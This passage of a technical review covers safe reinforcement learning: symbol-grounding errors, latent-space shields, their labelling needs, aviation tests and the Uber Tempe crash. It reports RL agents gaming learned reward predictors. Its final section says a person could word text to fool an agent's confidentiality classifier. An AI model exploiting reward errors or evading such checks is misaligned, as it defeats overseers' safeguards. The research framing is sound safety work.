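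Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that learns from the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule requires the same action in both cases, so a car whose classifier labels pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. Later the car gets a new rule for emergencies, which allows it to proceed if there are no pedestrians on the road. It then mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, detects no pedestrians, and drives on.

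They point out that a system can make this mistake and still be highly accurate on the task, in training and often in testing too. The same grounding would undermine a formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians, because the check would apply to whatever the classifier labels "pedestrian". The car would also explain its actions wrongly, reporting that it stopped for a red light that wasn't there. People are likely to miss the problem because in an ordinary program a variable named "pedestrian" means what the programmer intended.

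Direct labels for the symbols would prevent this, but the reason for learning from reward was to avoid those labels. Marconato and colleagues review several other remedies, including training on several tasks at once, and conclude that finding an effective one that doesn't require extensive labelling is still an open problem.

### Ten thousand tasks and one classifier

Each task rules out different renamings, so a classifier that has to fit several tasks has fewer ways to be wrong. The tasks "a before b" and "c before d" each allow 27 renamings, but only the correct naming fits both. The first task fixes a and b, the second fixes c and d, and giving e any of those four names would break one of the tasks.

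*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) applies this on a large scale, training one classifier and one policy on a fixed set of 10,000 temporal-logic formulas. Each formula has its own automaton, and all the automata share the classifier. The reward is much sparser than in the 2024 experiments. The agent receives 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it has made the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise.

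Pannacci and colleagues also made perception harder. The items in Umili and colleagues' grid never moved, so the classifier could succeed by memorising one image for each symbol. Pannacci and colleagues place the items at random in every episode, and their second environment is a continuous plane with coloured zones.

The comparison includes an agent with the true labels and an older method by Kuo and colleagues, from 2020, which also works without labels. The scores are average returns over five training runs, so 1 means that the agent always succeeds:

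| Tasks | Learned symbols | True symbols | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, sequences with an item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Plane, several sequences in parallel | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane, more sequences than in training | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
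| Plane, sequences with a zone to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

On the grid, having to learn the symbols barely hindered the agent. The classifier converged within a million steps, 5% of the training run, and learned faster on tasks with something to avoid, because each violation produces a signal. On the plane, its accuracy passed 95% but stayed below 100% on the parallel sequences, because it is hard to tell from an image whether the agent is close enough to a zone to count as inside it.

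In the last row, every agent failed, including the one with the true symbols. The classifier still learned to identify the zones with more than 95% accuracy, so grounding was not the obstacle on those tasks.

These results are strong evidence that variety among tasks can replace the detailed reward of 2024. Training still requires the true symbols, which the simulator uses to decide when each of 10,000 formulas is satisfied. Without a simulator, a person would have to judge every episode in about a million steps of trial and error. All the symbols also refer to the agent's location, and Pannacci and colleagues leave other kinds to future work. A proposition such as "the cup is full" could well be harder to learn.

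### One yes or no for each sequence

In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) study grounding from image sequences, each with a single label stating whether it satisfies a temporal-logic formula. In their illustration, the formula forbids packaging a product before inspection, and a classifier has to learn from these labels alone which images show packaging and which show inspection. A factory may already have such data if it records its work and which batches followed the rules. Training doesn't require an agent to act, so the method could prepare a labelling function before reinforcement learning begins.

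They avoid automata, which can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Instead, each proposition gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the method evaluates the formula directly on these numbers. This requires a definition of "and" for degrees of truth, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose a rule must hold at three steps, and the classifier's outputs make it true to degrees 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8:

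- **Minimum (Gödel semantics).** The result is 0.6. Only the second image affects it, so only that image's output gets a correction.
- **Product.** The result is 0.432. A change in any of the three values would change it, so training corrects all of them at once.

The experiments use three parallel streams of images, either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The formulas combine one to four rules and involve two to eight kinds of image. The results are averages over ten runs in each of four settings:

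| Kinds of image | Product: images correct | Product: sequences correct | Minimum: images correct | Minimum: sequences correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 93.3% | 97.0% | 32.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 89.2% | 96.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |

With eight kinds of image, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier in the bottom right corner therefore recognizes the images very poorly, yet it still gets 86% of the sequences right. A good score on whole sequences is thus weak evidence that a classifier has learned the symbols, but a team without image labels would have only that score to go by. This classifier's solution isn't strictly a reasoning shortcut, because it doesn't fit all the feedback.

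The method's clearest advantage is speed. With eight kinds of image, the logical part of each pass through the training data took at most 0.07 seconds, while two methods based on automata took between 2 and 10.5 seconds. All three were about equally accurate on short sequences. On sequences of 200 steps, with a formula involving eight kinds of image, the new method labelled 95.6% of images correctly, compared with 92.2% and 95.0% for the older methods.

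Andreoni and colleagues built the sequences artificially and computed the labels from the true image classes. They know of no real data set of the required size with such labels. In a factory, whoever decides that a batch broke the packaging rule has to recognise packaging and inspection. Judging each batch takes much less work than judging each image, but it requires the same knowledge, and a careless inspector would teach the classifier the wrong symbols.

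### Labelling every step in advance

It may be better to collect direct labels once and reuse the resulting classifier for every later task. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary classifier on a fixed set of recorded runs in which every step is labelled with its true propositions. When the agent gets a new reward machine, it uses the classifier to label its own images, runs the machine on those labels and learns from the resulting reward. It never receives the true reward that the methods based on Neural Reward Machines require.

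Rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task are hard to learn from, so the agent also estimates how close it is to making each proposition true or false. From the same recordings, it learns two value functions for each proposition, one for making it true and one for making it false. For "red and triangle" it takes the smaller of the values for "red" and "triangle", and for "red or triangle" the larger. These are rough approximations, since being close to a red circle and a blue triangle doesn't bring the agent any closer to a red triangle. But the estimates only guide exploration, and the reward machine still defines success.

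In a grid with coloured shapes, the recordings were 5,000 runs of 100 random steps. The agent then learned to visit three triangles in a set order, and to visit three colours in order while avoiding all triangles. It succeeded at both tasks in every test episode. In a simulated robot world with two drawers and three boxes, there were 350 recordings, none of which involved deliberately handling more than one box. The agent still learned to pick up all three in order. On a harder task, finding the green box in a closed drawer and lifting it, its average score was 0.61 out of 1.

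Li and colleagues compared this with a network that predicts the reward for each whole task directly, without separate symbols. In the robot world, agents trained on that network's predictions collected high predicted rewards but almost no true reward, because they had found situations that the network wrongly scored as success. Any agent trained on its own reward predictions can do this, including one with separate symbols, because training rewards it for reaching states that the classifier mislabels. For the agents with separate symbols in these experiments, higher predicted reward always went with higher true reward, but Li and colleagues warn that wrong symbols could lead to unintended or harmful behaviour.

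Perception was easy in both worlds. The "images" of the grid already encode each cell's colour and shape in separate channels, and the robot's observations are lists of positions. The labels came from a hand-written function that reads the simulator. People could supply them instead, but at two seconds per step, labelling the 500,000 steps in the grid recordings would take about 280 hours for five propositions.

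Writing a reward machine has become easier than learning what its symbols refer to. Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer o3, to translate four task descriptions into reward machines, five times each. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks and got one transition wrong every time on the most complicated one, while o3 made no mistakes. The translation didn't require either model to recognize a red triangle in the grid.

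### Pretrained models as labellers

A vision-language model can recognize a red triangle or a coffee machine to some extent, because it was trained on huge numbers of images with text. A designer can send it each camera frame, ask whether the robot is at the coffee machine and use the answer as the label. In their 2024 work with the gold-mining robot, Li and colleagues listed pretrained models among the possible sources of labels, provided the agent treats the answers as fallible.

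This source of meaning has an advantage over reward because the model doesn't learn what a pedestrian is from the formula. A rule that treats pedestrians and red lights alike therefore doesn't lead it to confuse them. Parac, Ardon and colleagues rely on this in three simulated domains. In Athalye and colleagues' tests on a real robot, though, misread predicates caused all five failures with the juicer.

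Average accuracy on photographs isn't enough to show whether such a model can drive a reward machine, because one false answer can spoil a whole run. If each frame without coffee has an independent 1% chance of producing a false "yes", the chance of at least one false "yes" in 100 such frames is 63%.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps when the errors are independent. If each answer is right with probability 0.9, a majority of five is then right 99% of the time. But a model that mistakes a soup dispenser for a coffee machine will probably do so all five times, in which case the majority is no better than a single answer. Viewing the object from another angle may help more than asking again.

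The agent could also use the model's stated confidence, as the methods for uncertain labels do. That works only if answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and a designer can check this only with labelled frames from the robot's own camera. The designer may also define a symbol more precisely than ordinary language does. For example, "at the coffee machine" might mean within half a metre, because the gripper reaches no further. A pretrained model's labels reflect the ordinary meaning of the phrase, not the designer's threshold. Even if the prompt stated the threshold, the model would have to judge the distance from the image.

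### Testing a symbol before a shield relies on it

Testing a symbol takes far fewer labels than learning it, and the best test images depend on how the classifier was trained. After training on rewards or on whole sequences, the main worry is a symbol whose meaning the task did not determine. For example, ten pictures of lava are enough to expose a classifier that labels lava "empty cell". A classifier trained on recorded steps needs a test on images from the finished policy, which may reach states that are missing from the recordings. For a pretrained model, the most useful images are those that score near the designer's threshold.

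A shield also needs an estimate of how often the classifier misses a hazard. If the classifier recognises the lava in all of 300 independent test images that contain it, its miss rate under the same conditions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Overall accuracy can't replace this test, because a classifier that never detects lava can still be 98% accurate if lava appears in 2% of images.

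## Constraints stated over learned representations

If nobody can be sure what a learned "lava" symbol refers to, a system can do without it. Since 2021, several teams have had the agent learn a compressed representation of the world from images and predict constraint violations from that, so no named part of the system stands for lava, distance or speed.

The compressed description is called a latent state. It is a list of numbers (544 in one system) that a neural network computes from the images so far, and nobody gives the numbers names. It belongs to a world model, which has three parts:

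1. The encoder turns each new image and the previous latent state into the current latent state.
2. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. Further networks estimate from a latent state how much reward the agent gets there and whether it has broken the rule.

The agent can simulate the future without generating images by applying the dynamics model repeatedly. The latent state also carries over information from earlier images, so it can serve as a belief. For example, it can encode speed, which a single still image doesn't show.

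### A shield that simulates the next steps

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, built a shield from such a model and called the method latent shielding. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates several futures that start with the proposed action and then follow the agent's policy. If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tests other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks one at random.

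Early in training, the predictor may classify every state as unsafe. The shield then blocks exploration, and the agent never collects the images that would correct the predictor. He et al. therefore leave the shield off for the first ten episodes of their grid task and phase it in over the next twenty, so the agent has no protection in the episodes when it has had the least training.

In that task, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a grid and must reach targets without entering red squares. The shield simulated 20 futures of two steps each. He and colleagues compared it with no shield and with a shield that looks ahead in the real simulator, which amounts to having a state oracle. These are averages over five training runs, with a new layout in every episode:

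| Shield | Reward per test episode | Violations per test episode | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,825 | 33.7 | 15,309 |
| Latent | 8,084 | 4.5 | 14,018 |
| Real simulator | 1,938 | 0 | 0 |

The latent shield cut violations after training by a factor of seven and increased the reward. It cut violations during training by only 8%, which is less than the variation between runs. On a fixed layout, training violations fell by almost half. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up the formal guarantee of earlier shields, and that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are.

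### How many simulated runs are enough

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea by adding a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, that takes over when the shield rejects an action. They also trained safety critics, networks that estimate the risk beyond the end of each simulation, so the shield can approximate a 30-step lookahead by simulating 15 steps. They then calculated how many runs the shield has to simulate.

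Let p be the probability of a violation in the next H steps according to the model, and let p̂ be the fraction of m independent simulated runs that contain one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To estimate p within 0.05 with 99% confidence, the shield needs 200 × ln 200, or about 1,060, runs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the image or the number of possible states, so sampling is feasible even when listing every state is not. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the number to about 26,500 runs.

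The bound covers only the error from sampling a finite number of simulated runs. Suppose a car has a 0.1% chance of skidding into a wall at every step, but the learned model has no skids in it. The true risk over 30 steps is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, yet the simulated runs will show no crash, however many the shield samples.

If the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most α at each step (in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any event), the predicted risk over H steps can be off by up to about Hα. To keep this part of the error below 0.05 over 30 steps, α must be below 0.0017. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data would ensure such accuracy in a small world where the agent can count transitions. By their formula, with four actions and four possible next cells, the agent would have to try each action more than 40 million times in every cell. They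 give no such figure for images. Their world model, DreamerV3, is trained to reduce this error, but they don't measure by how much it does.

### *Seaquest* without the simulator's memory

Unlike the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for *Seaquest*, approximate model-based shielding needs only the screen once training is over. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on five Atari games with 512 simulated runs per decision, and the shield approved an action if at most five of the runs contained a violation. The table compares it on three of the games with plain DreamerV3 and with a version that adjusts a penalty weight during training:

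| Game | Violations: plain | Violations: penalty | Violations: shield | Best score: plain | Best score: penalty | Best score: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 1,940 | 145,550 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 97,200 | 117,200 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,365 | 2,367 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, but 40,147 violations is still a lot. In *Enduro*, an older algorithm with neither a world model nor a shield crashed less often (108,000 times). Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores are for the best episode of that run, so the very high *Seaquest* score may be largely due to luck.

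*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), by the same two researchers, returns to *Seaquest* with five runs per method and reports average rewards. The 2023 shield earns 2,350 under a similar rule and plain DreamerV3 earns 2,440, so the shield no longer has a large advantage in reward.

RECREG differs from the earlier method in two ways. First, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, not the agent's ordinary policy. It therefore lets a submarine stay down longer if the backup policy could still surface it in time, even if the submarine would run out of oxygen under the ordinary policy. Second, RECREG handles rules that depend on history, such as "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". During training, an automaton reads the true propositions and marks each violation. The world model learns to predict these marks from its latent state, so the shield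 doesn't have to run the automaton after training.

The next table gives results for the diver rule and for a simulated robot that must reach goals without entering hazard zones, using 64-by-64-pixel images from a front camera:

| Method | *Seaquest*: reward | *Seaquest*: violation rate | Robot: reward | Robot: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DreamerV3 | 2,440 | 0.0018 | 22.2 | 0.056 |
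| Adjusted penalty | 580 | 0.0002 | 19.1 | 0.011 |
| 2023 shield | 2,480 | 0.0002 | 16.7 | 0.004 |
| RECREG | 2,700 | 0.0003 | 17.3 | 0.005 |

Both shields work, but five runs are too few to tell whether one works better than the other. On the robot task, they reduce the reward by about a quarter.

RECREG also has a theorem that the agent stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε if the risk limits at each step add up to at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli can apply this directly in small worlds with known dynamics. In the image experiments, they allow a risk of 0.01 at every step, and a *Seaquest* episode can last 27,000 steps. The limits then add up to 270, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A total risk of 5% would require a limit of about 0.000002 per step. The shield simulates 512 runs before each action, but even if every run were safe, it would need about 2.5 million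 to support that limit with 99% confidence.

RECREG also makes a small error in one proof, where it allows a model error of ε/H per step and concludes that the predicted risk is off by at most ε/2. In the skidding example, H is 30 and the error per step is 0.001, so ε is 0.03. The prediction should then be off by at most 1.5 percentage points, but it is off by almost 3. Halving the permitted error per step would fix the proof.

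### Spilled sweets and falling blocks

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the latent state for hazards that are hard to write as a formula. A robot arm has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody has a good equation for how sweets slide around in a soft bag, and the camera can't see them until they fall out.

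People can, however, recognise a spill in a picture. From pictures labelled safe or unsafe, Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier ℓ(z), which is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. They then compute a second function:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where the maximum runs over the robot's actions and z′ is the state that the world model predicts after each one. V is negative if a failure has happened or if no sequence of actions can prevent one. If the arm has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards, ℓ is still positive because no sweets have fallen, but V may already be negative. The filter takes over from the robot's normal policy, or from a human operator, when the proposed action would bring V below a small positive threshold.

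Only visible failures need labels, because the calculation finds the states that lead to them. In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when they were on the table.

Over 50 runs of this task, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter, compared with 36% without it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. A rival filter based on estimated risk reduced falls to 22% of runs, but only at a setting where 70% of runs ended with the green block still on the table. On a real arm with a policy that tended to spill, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though about a quarter of runs still had one. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi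 Reachability* (2026), a thesis, tests the same kind of filter for obstacle avoidance on a real humanoid robot.

These results are encouraging, but V is the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It lacks even the confidence interval that a count of simulated runs provides.

### What the encoder throws away

No filter can distinguish two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state. The symbolic state in *Road Runner* had the same problem, but here nobody chose what to leave out. An encoder learns to keep information that helps it predict, and information about a small hazard may not help much.

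Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure how many safe moves a filter must reject in order to block the unsafe ones. They sort recorded moves into cells of similar latent states and similar actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe moves that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe move. If a log contains 200 safe moves and 40 of them share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then reject at least those 40 safe moves to reject every unsafe move in the log. A classifier that reads the exact latent state can do better within a cell, but not where two latent states are identical.

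Three designs were compared on a navigation task with camera images. The first trains a classifier on top of a finished world model, the second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With its filter, the agent had the fewest safe actions blocked and reached the most goals.

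Mootz and colleagues also use conformal prediction to give the filter a guarantee that doesn't depend on the accuracy of the world model. The filter assigns each proposed action a danger score. If the threshold is the lowest score among 99 unsafe actions not used in training, a new unsafe action from the same source has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it, because the new action is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. This is the most solid guarantee any of these methods has for images. It applies to a single step, requires a backup policy that keeps the agent safe, and fails if the agent meets hazards of a different kind from those in the 99 examples.

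A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but only if the camera recorded it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot must lift a pan of wax before it overheats. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. When the training data included infrared images, the robot lifted the pan every time.

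*When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with errors in the dynamics model. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes when the next image arrives. The filter covers a wider range of possible states when recent differences have been larger, and it bases its decision on the worst state in that range. This makes the robot more cautious after the model has made errors, but it can't help with the first error, such as when the robot first meets a patch of ice.

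### The labels behind each method

It is tempting to conclude that these methods have got rid of the state oracle. At run time they have, but every one of them learns from a signal that says when the rule was broken:

| Method | What training requires | Source in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding | Safe or unsafe, at every step | The simulator |
| Approximate model-based shielding | The true propositions, at every step | Labels tied to the true game state |
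| Latent safety filters | Safe or unsafe, for each image | The simulator; people for the Skittles |
| RECREG | The true propositions, at every step, for the automaton | The simulator |
| Separate safety encoder | Whether the backup policy could still recover after each action | Recorded trials of the backup policy |

Methods that state constraints over learned representations still need an oracle, but to label training data rather than to report the state at run time. In Mootz and colleagues' comparison, the design that relied most on these labels performed best. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a failure at run time with an image of what to avoid, so the system doesn't need retraining for each new rule. But the filter then has to classify which other situations count as the same failure, and the user has no definition to check the results against.

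The move is still very useful because, as with the test aircraft, the finished system can run without the source of the labels. The labels also describe outcomes rather than causes. In *Road Runner*, a label such as "the runner lost a life" covers deaths from land mines, even if nobody listed mines as a hazard or trained a mine detector.

How practical hand labelling is depends on when the labels are needed. Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings with the Skittles in advance and labelled them by hand. The Atari agents learned from 10 million steps of their own play, and at one second per step a person would need about 2,800 hours to label those steps. An agent that keeps learning after deployment has no separate training period, so it needs labels at run time too.

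The model also can't learn from the labels about events that never occurred in the data. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with a simulated car whose world model was trained on data with no right turns. The filter treated a state as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. It was too cautious because the data lacked a way to escape. If the data had lacked a danger instead, as in the skidding example, the filter would have treated some unsafe states as safe.

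A proof over named variables also has gaps, but an engineer can check assumptions such as the detector's margin of error one at a time. For a learned representation, the corresponding condition concerns probabilities over lists of unnamed numbers, which nobody can measure on a road. According to Nakamura and colleagues, what remains is an assurance that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

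That representation has to include failures, so someone has to produce examples of them. For the Skittles task, 150 of the recordings were deliberate spills, which were inexpensive to stage. No team can record pedestrian collisions this way, so it would have to simulate them. A simulator provides the labels automatically, but its images are not of real streets.

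## How the assumption limits deployment

Engineers can move a learned controller from a simulator to a street, but they can't take the simulator's record of the true state with it. This suggests an argument that formally constrained reinforcement learning is not ready for real use:

1. The safety guarantee holds only if the symbolic state is right, or is wrong by no more than the proof allows.
2. Outside a simulator, the system has to infer the symbolic state from sensor data.
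3. The inference sometimes errs in ways that the proof doesn't cover.
4. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to the real system.

Fulton and colleagues make a similar argument, writing that the usual assumptions of verification "break down" in real autonomous systems. Premise 1 follows from the theorems. A car with a wrong symbolic state may still stop in time, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and how far they hold depends on the setting. A pressure gauge and a pedestrian detector both turn sensor data into symbols, but engineers know the gauge's error to within a small margin and have no such figure for the detector.

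### Learned controllers in the air

Aviation researchers have run several tests of learned controllers with an added safety check, mostly where instruments supply the symbolic state. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that steer a small spacecraft around another one to inspect it. They tested the networks with quadcopters in a cage, which flew scaled-down versions of the spacecraft's path. A run-time filter checked each command against six safety constraints and replaced any unsafe command with the closest safe one. They had not enforced these constraints during training. They report that the networks and the filter coped with real-world disturbances.

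A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured the quadcopters' positions, which is nearly as close to a state oracle as a physical test can get. A spacecraft in orbit would have to measure its distance from the other craft with its own sensors, but it might not need much accuracy because it moves slowly. One constraint limits its speed to 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre between the two centres, which gives 0.32 metres per second at 60 metres. At the filter's assumed deceleration of 0.078 metres per second squared, the spacecraft can stop from that speed within about 0.7 metres. The model treats each craft as a sphere with a radius of 5 metres, so the gap between them is 50 metres. A position error of several metres, which took the car past the stop sign, would therefore do no harm here.

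The reward depends on which parts of the surface the spacecraft has already seen, which is harder to measure. The simulation also computed the direction of the nearest group of uninspected points and gave it to some of the networks. In orbit, the spacecraft would have to work out from its own images which parts it had already seen.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) present a network, developed at Boeing, that plans a route around another aircraft and back to the original course. They demonstrated it in 2021 on a full-sized aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, near Moses Lake, Washington. The network's input is eight numbers: the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the other aircraft and to the goal. These come from GPS and ADS-B, a radio signal that aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The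 method assumes that all eight numbers are exactly right.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started too close together. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a safety layer. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes one that Collins Aerospace built for a collision-avoidance demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder. The layer predicts where both aircraft will fly, checks whether the network's plan keeps them far enough apart, and can choose a backup planner's plan instead. Cofer also lists a scenario with a deliberately defective network, which is a sensible test because a good network would seldom trigger the check.

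The assumption of a state oracle nearly holds here for every aircraft that broadcasts its position, because GPS is usually accurate to a few metres and Cofer counts two aircraft as dangerously close at 2,750 metres. But a glider without a transmitter would be missing from the symbolic state, like an obstacle that a detector misses. The method is meant for uncontrolled airspace, where such aircraft are most likely.

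A short list of inputs also makes the network easier to check. Cofer reports that an analysis with the verification tool Marabou established that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. The analysis also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This fault is in the policy, so a perfect state oracle would not remove it.

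Dogfight tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16, relied on people for the safety check. Machine-learning agents flew it against a piloted F-16, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that they never had to during the dogfights. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the military had previously used autonomy only for predictable parts of flight with known rules, such as keeping jets from hitting the ground. The X-62 has also flown 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights using live infrared sensor data, according to DefenseScoop. These flights also tested perception, because infrared data does not come as a list of aircraft and their positions.

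*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned test that combines both kinds of check. A neural network would steer an aircraft into formation with a piloted one, while software enforced collision avoidance and a geofence. A safety pilot could take over at any time.

Power grids and industrial plants resemble these cases, since meters report voltage, pressure and temperature directly. The water-tank shield, for example, needs only a level gauge. But meters also fail. Fulton and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about small modifications, and its two fatal crashes also involved a wrong symbolic state. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software that relied on that sensor alone kept pushing the nose down. Comparing it with the aircraft's second sensor of the same kind would have revealed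 the fault. A second gauge is fairly cheap to add, but a second image classifier is a less effective check, because classifiers trained on similar pictures often make the same mistakes.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was not a constrained learner, and the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, mentions no formal proof. But the software did keep a symbolic state, a list of nearby objects with a class, a position and a predicted path for each. The NTSB reconstructed what this list contained for the woman:

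| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
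| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had enough time to stop. It was travelling at 20 metres per second and was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected the woman. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was still about 48 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle.

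The table shows that the software never classified the woman correctly, but that error alone need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid a bicycle too. The more serious problem was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object with no record of movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was.

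When an object kept the same class for long enough, the software predicted its path from its recent positions and a typical goal for that class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal, so the software could not represent an intention to cross there. It could still have predicted the crossing from the woman's speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

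The margin for position error in Hunt and colleagues' method would not have helped. The software tracked the woman until the crash, and the NTSB attributes the failure to errors in her class and predicted path, not her position. Suppose a shield had used this list to enforce the rule "never drive into the predicted path of another road user". Its proof would have remained correct, but the shield would have let the car continue at full speed until about a second and a half before impact, when the car could no longer stop in time within the braking limits.

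A shield could avoid relying on classes and goals by assuming that any object may move in any direction at walking pace. A person can walk about 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so this rule would probably have made the car slow down as soon as it detected the woman. But the car would also slow down for everyone standing near the kerb. Predicted goals let a car drive at a normal speed, but they add another possible source of error to the symbolic state.

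Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company's staff knew about this hazard. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect such crossings, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The land mine in *Road Runner* poses the same problem, except that in Uber's case people knew about the hazard.

The symbolic state was only one of the causes. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but held back the brakes for one second in case of a false alarm. It then slowed the car only gradually, because its designers had ruled out hard braking when it could not prevent a collision. The safety driver had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo,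 which made the car, suggest that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A safety check with its own sensors can catch mistakes that a shield would repeat if it used the main system's object list.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Engineers can therefore repair a gap in the symbolic state once they know about it, but a simulation of a known case gives little evidence about the gaps that remain.

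### Confidential files and software agents

A software agent that reads files and sends email can avoid the problem for some rules, because it acts through tool calls, which are already symbolic. A call to the email tool contains the recipient's address and the attachment's name as exact text. If the rule is "never send email to an address outside the company", a shield can enforce it by comparing the address with a list. Premise 2 fails here, since the shield reads the relevant facts directly from the call. The guarantee therefore holds in real use, provided the agent has no other way to send messages.

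The rule "never send a confidential file outside the company" can't be checked from the call alone. The call contains the file's name, but whether the file is confidential depends on its contents and sometimes on the date, since a merger may be secret only until Monday. Each file's owner could label it, but the labels would be only as reliable as the owners, and a file the agent had just created would have no label.

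Another solution is a classifier that reads the file. Suppose the agent tries to send 1,000 attachments a day, 50 of them confidential, and the classifier is right 98% of the time on both kinds. On average, it lets one confidential file through every day and blocks 19 harmless ones. This may be acceptable as office policy, but it doesn't guarantee that confidential files stay inside. The accuracy may also fall, because a person who wants a file can write instructions or choose wording to make the classifier more likely to err.

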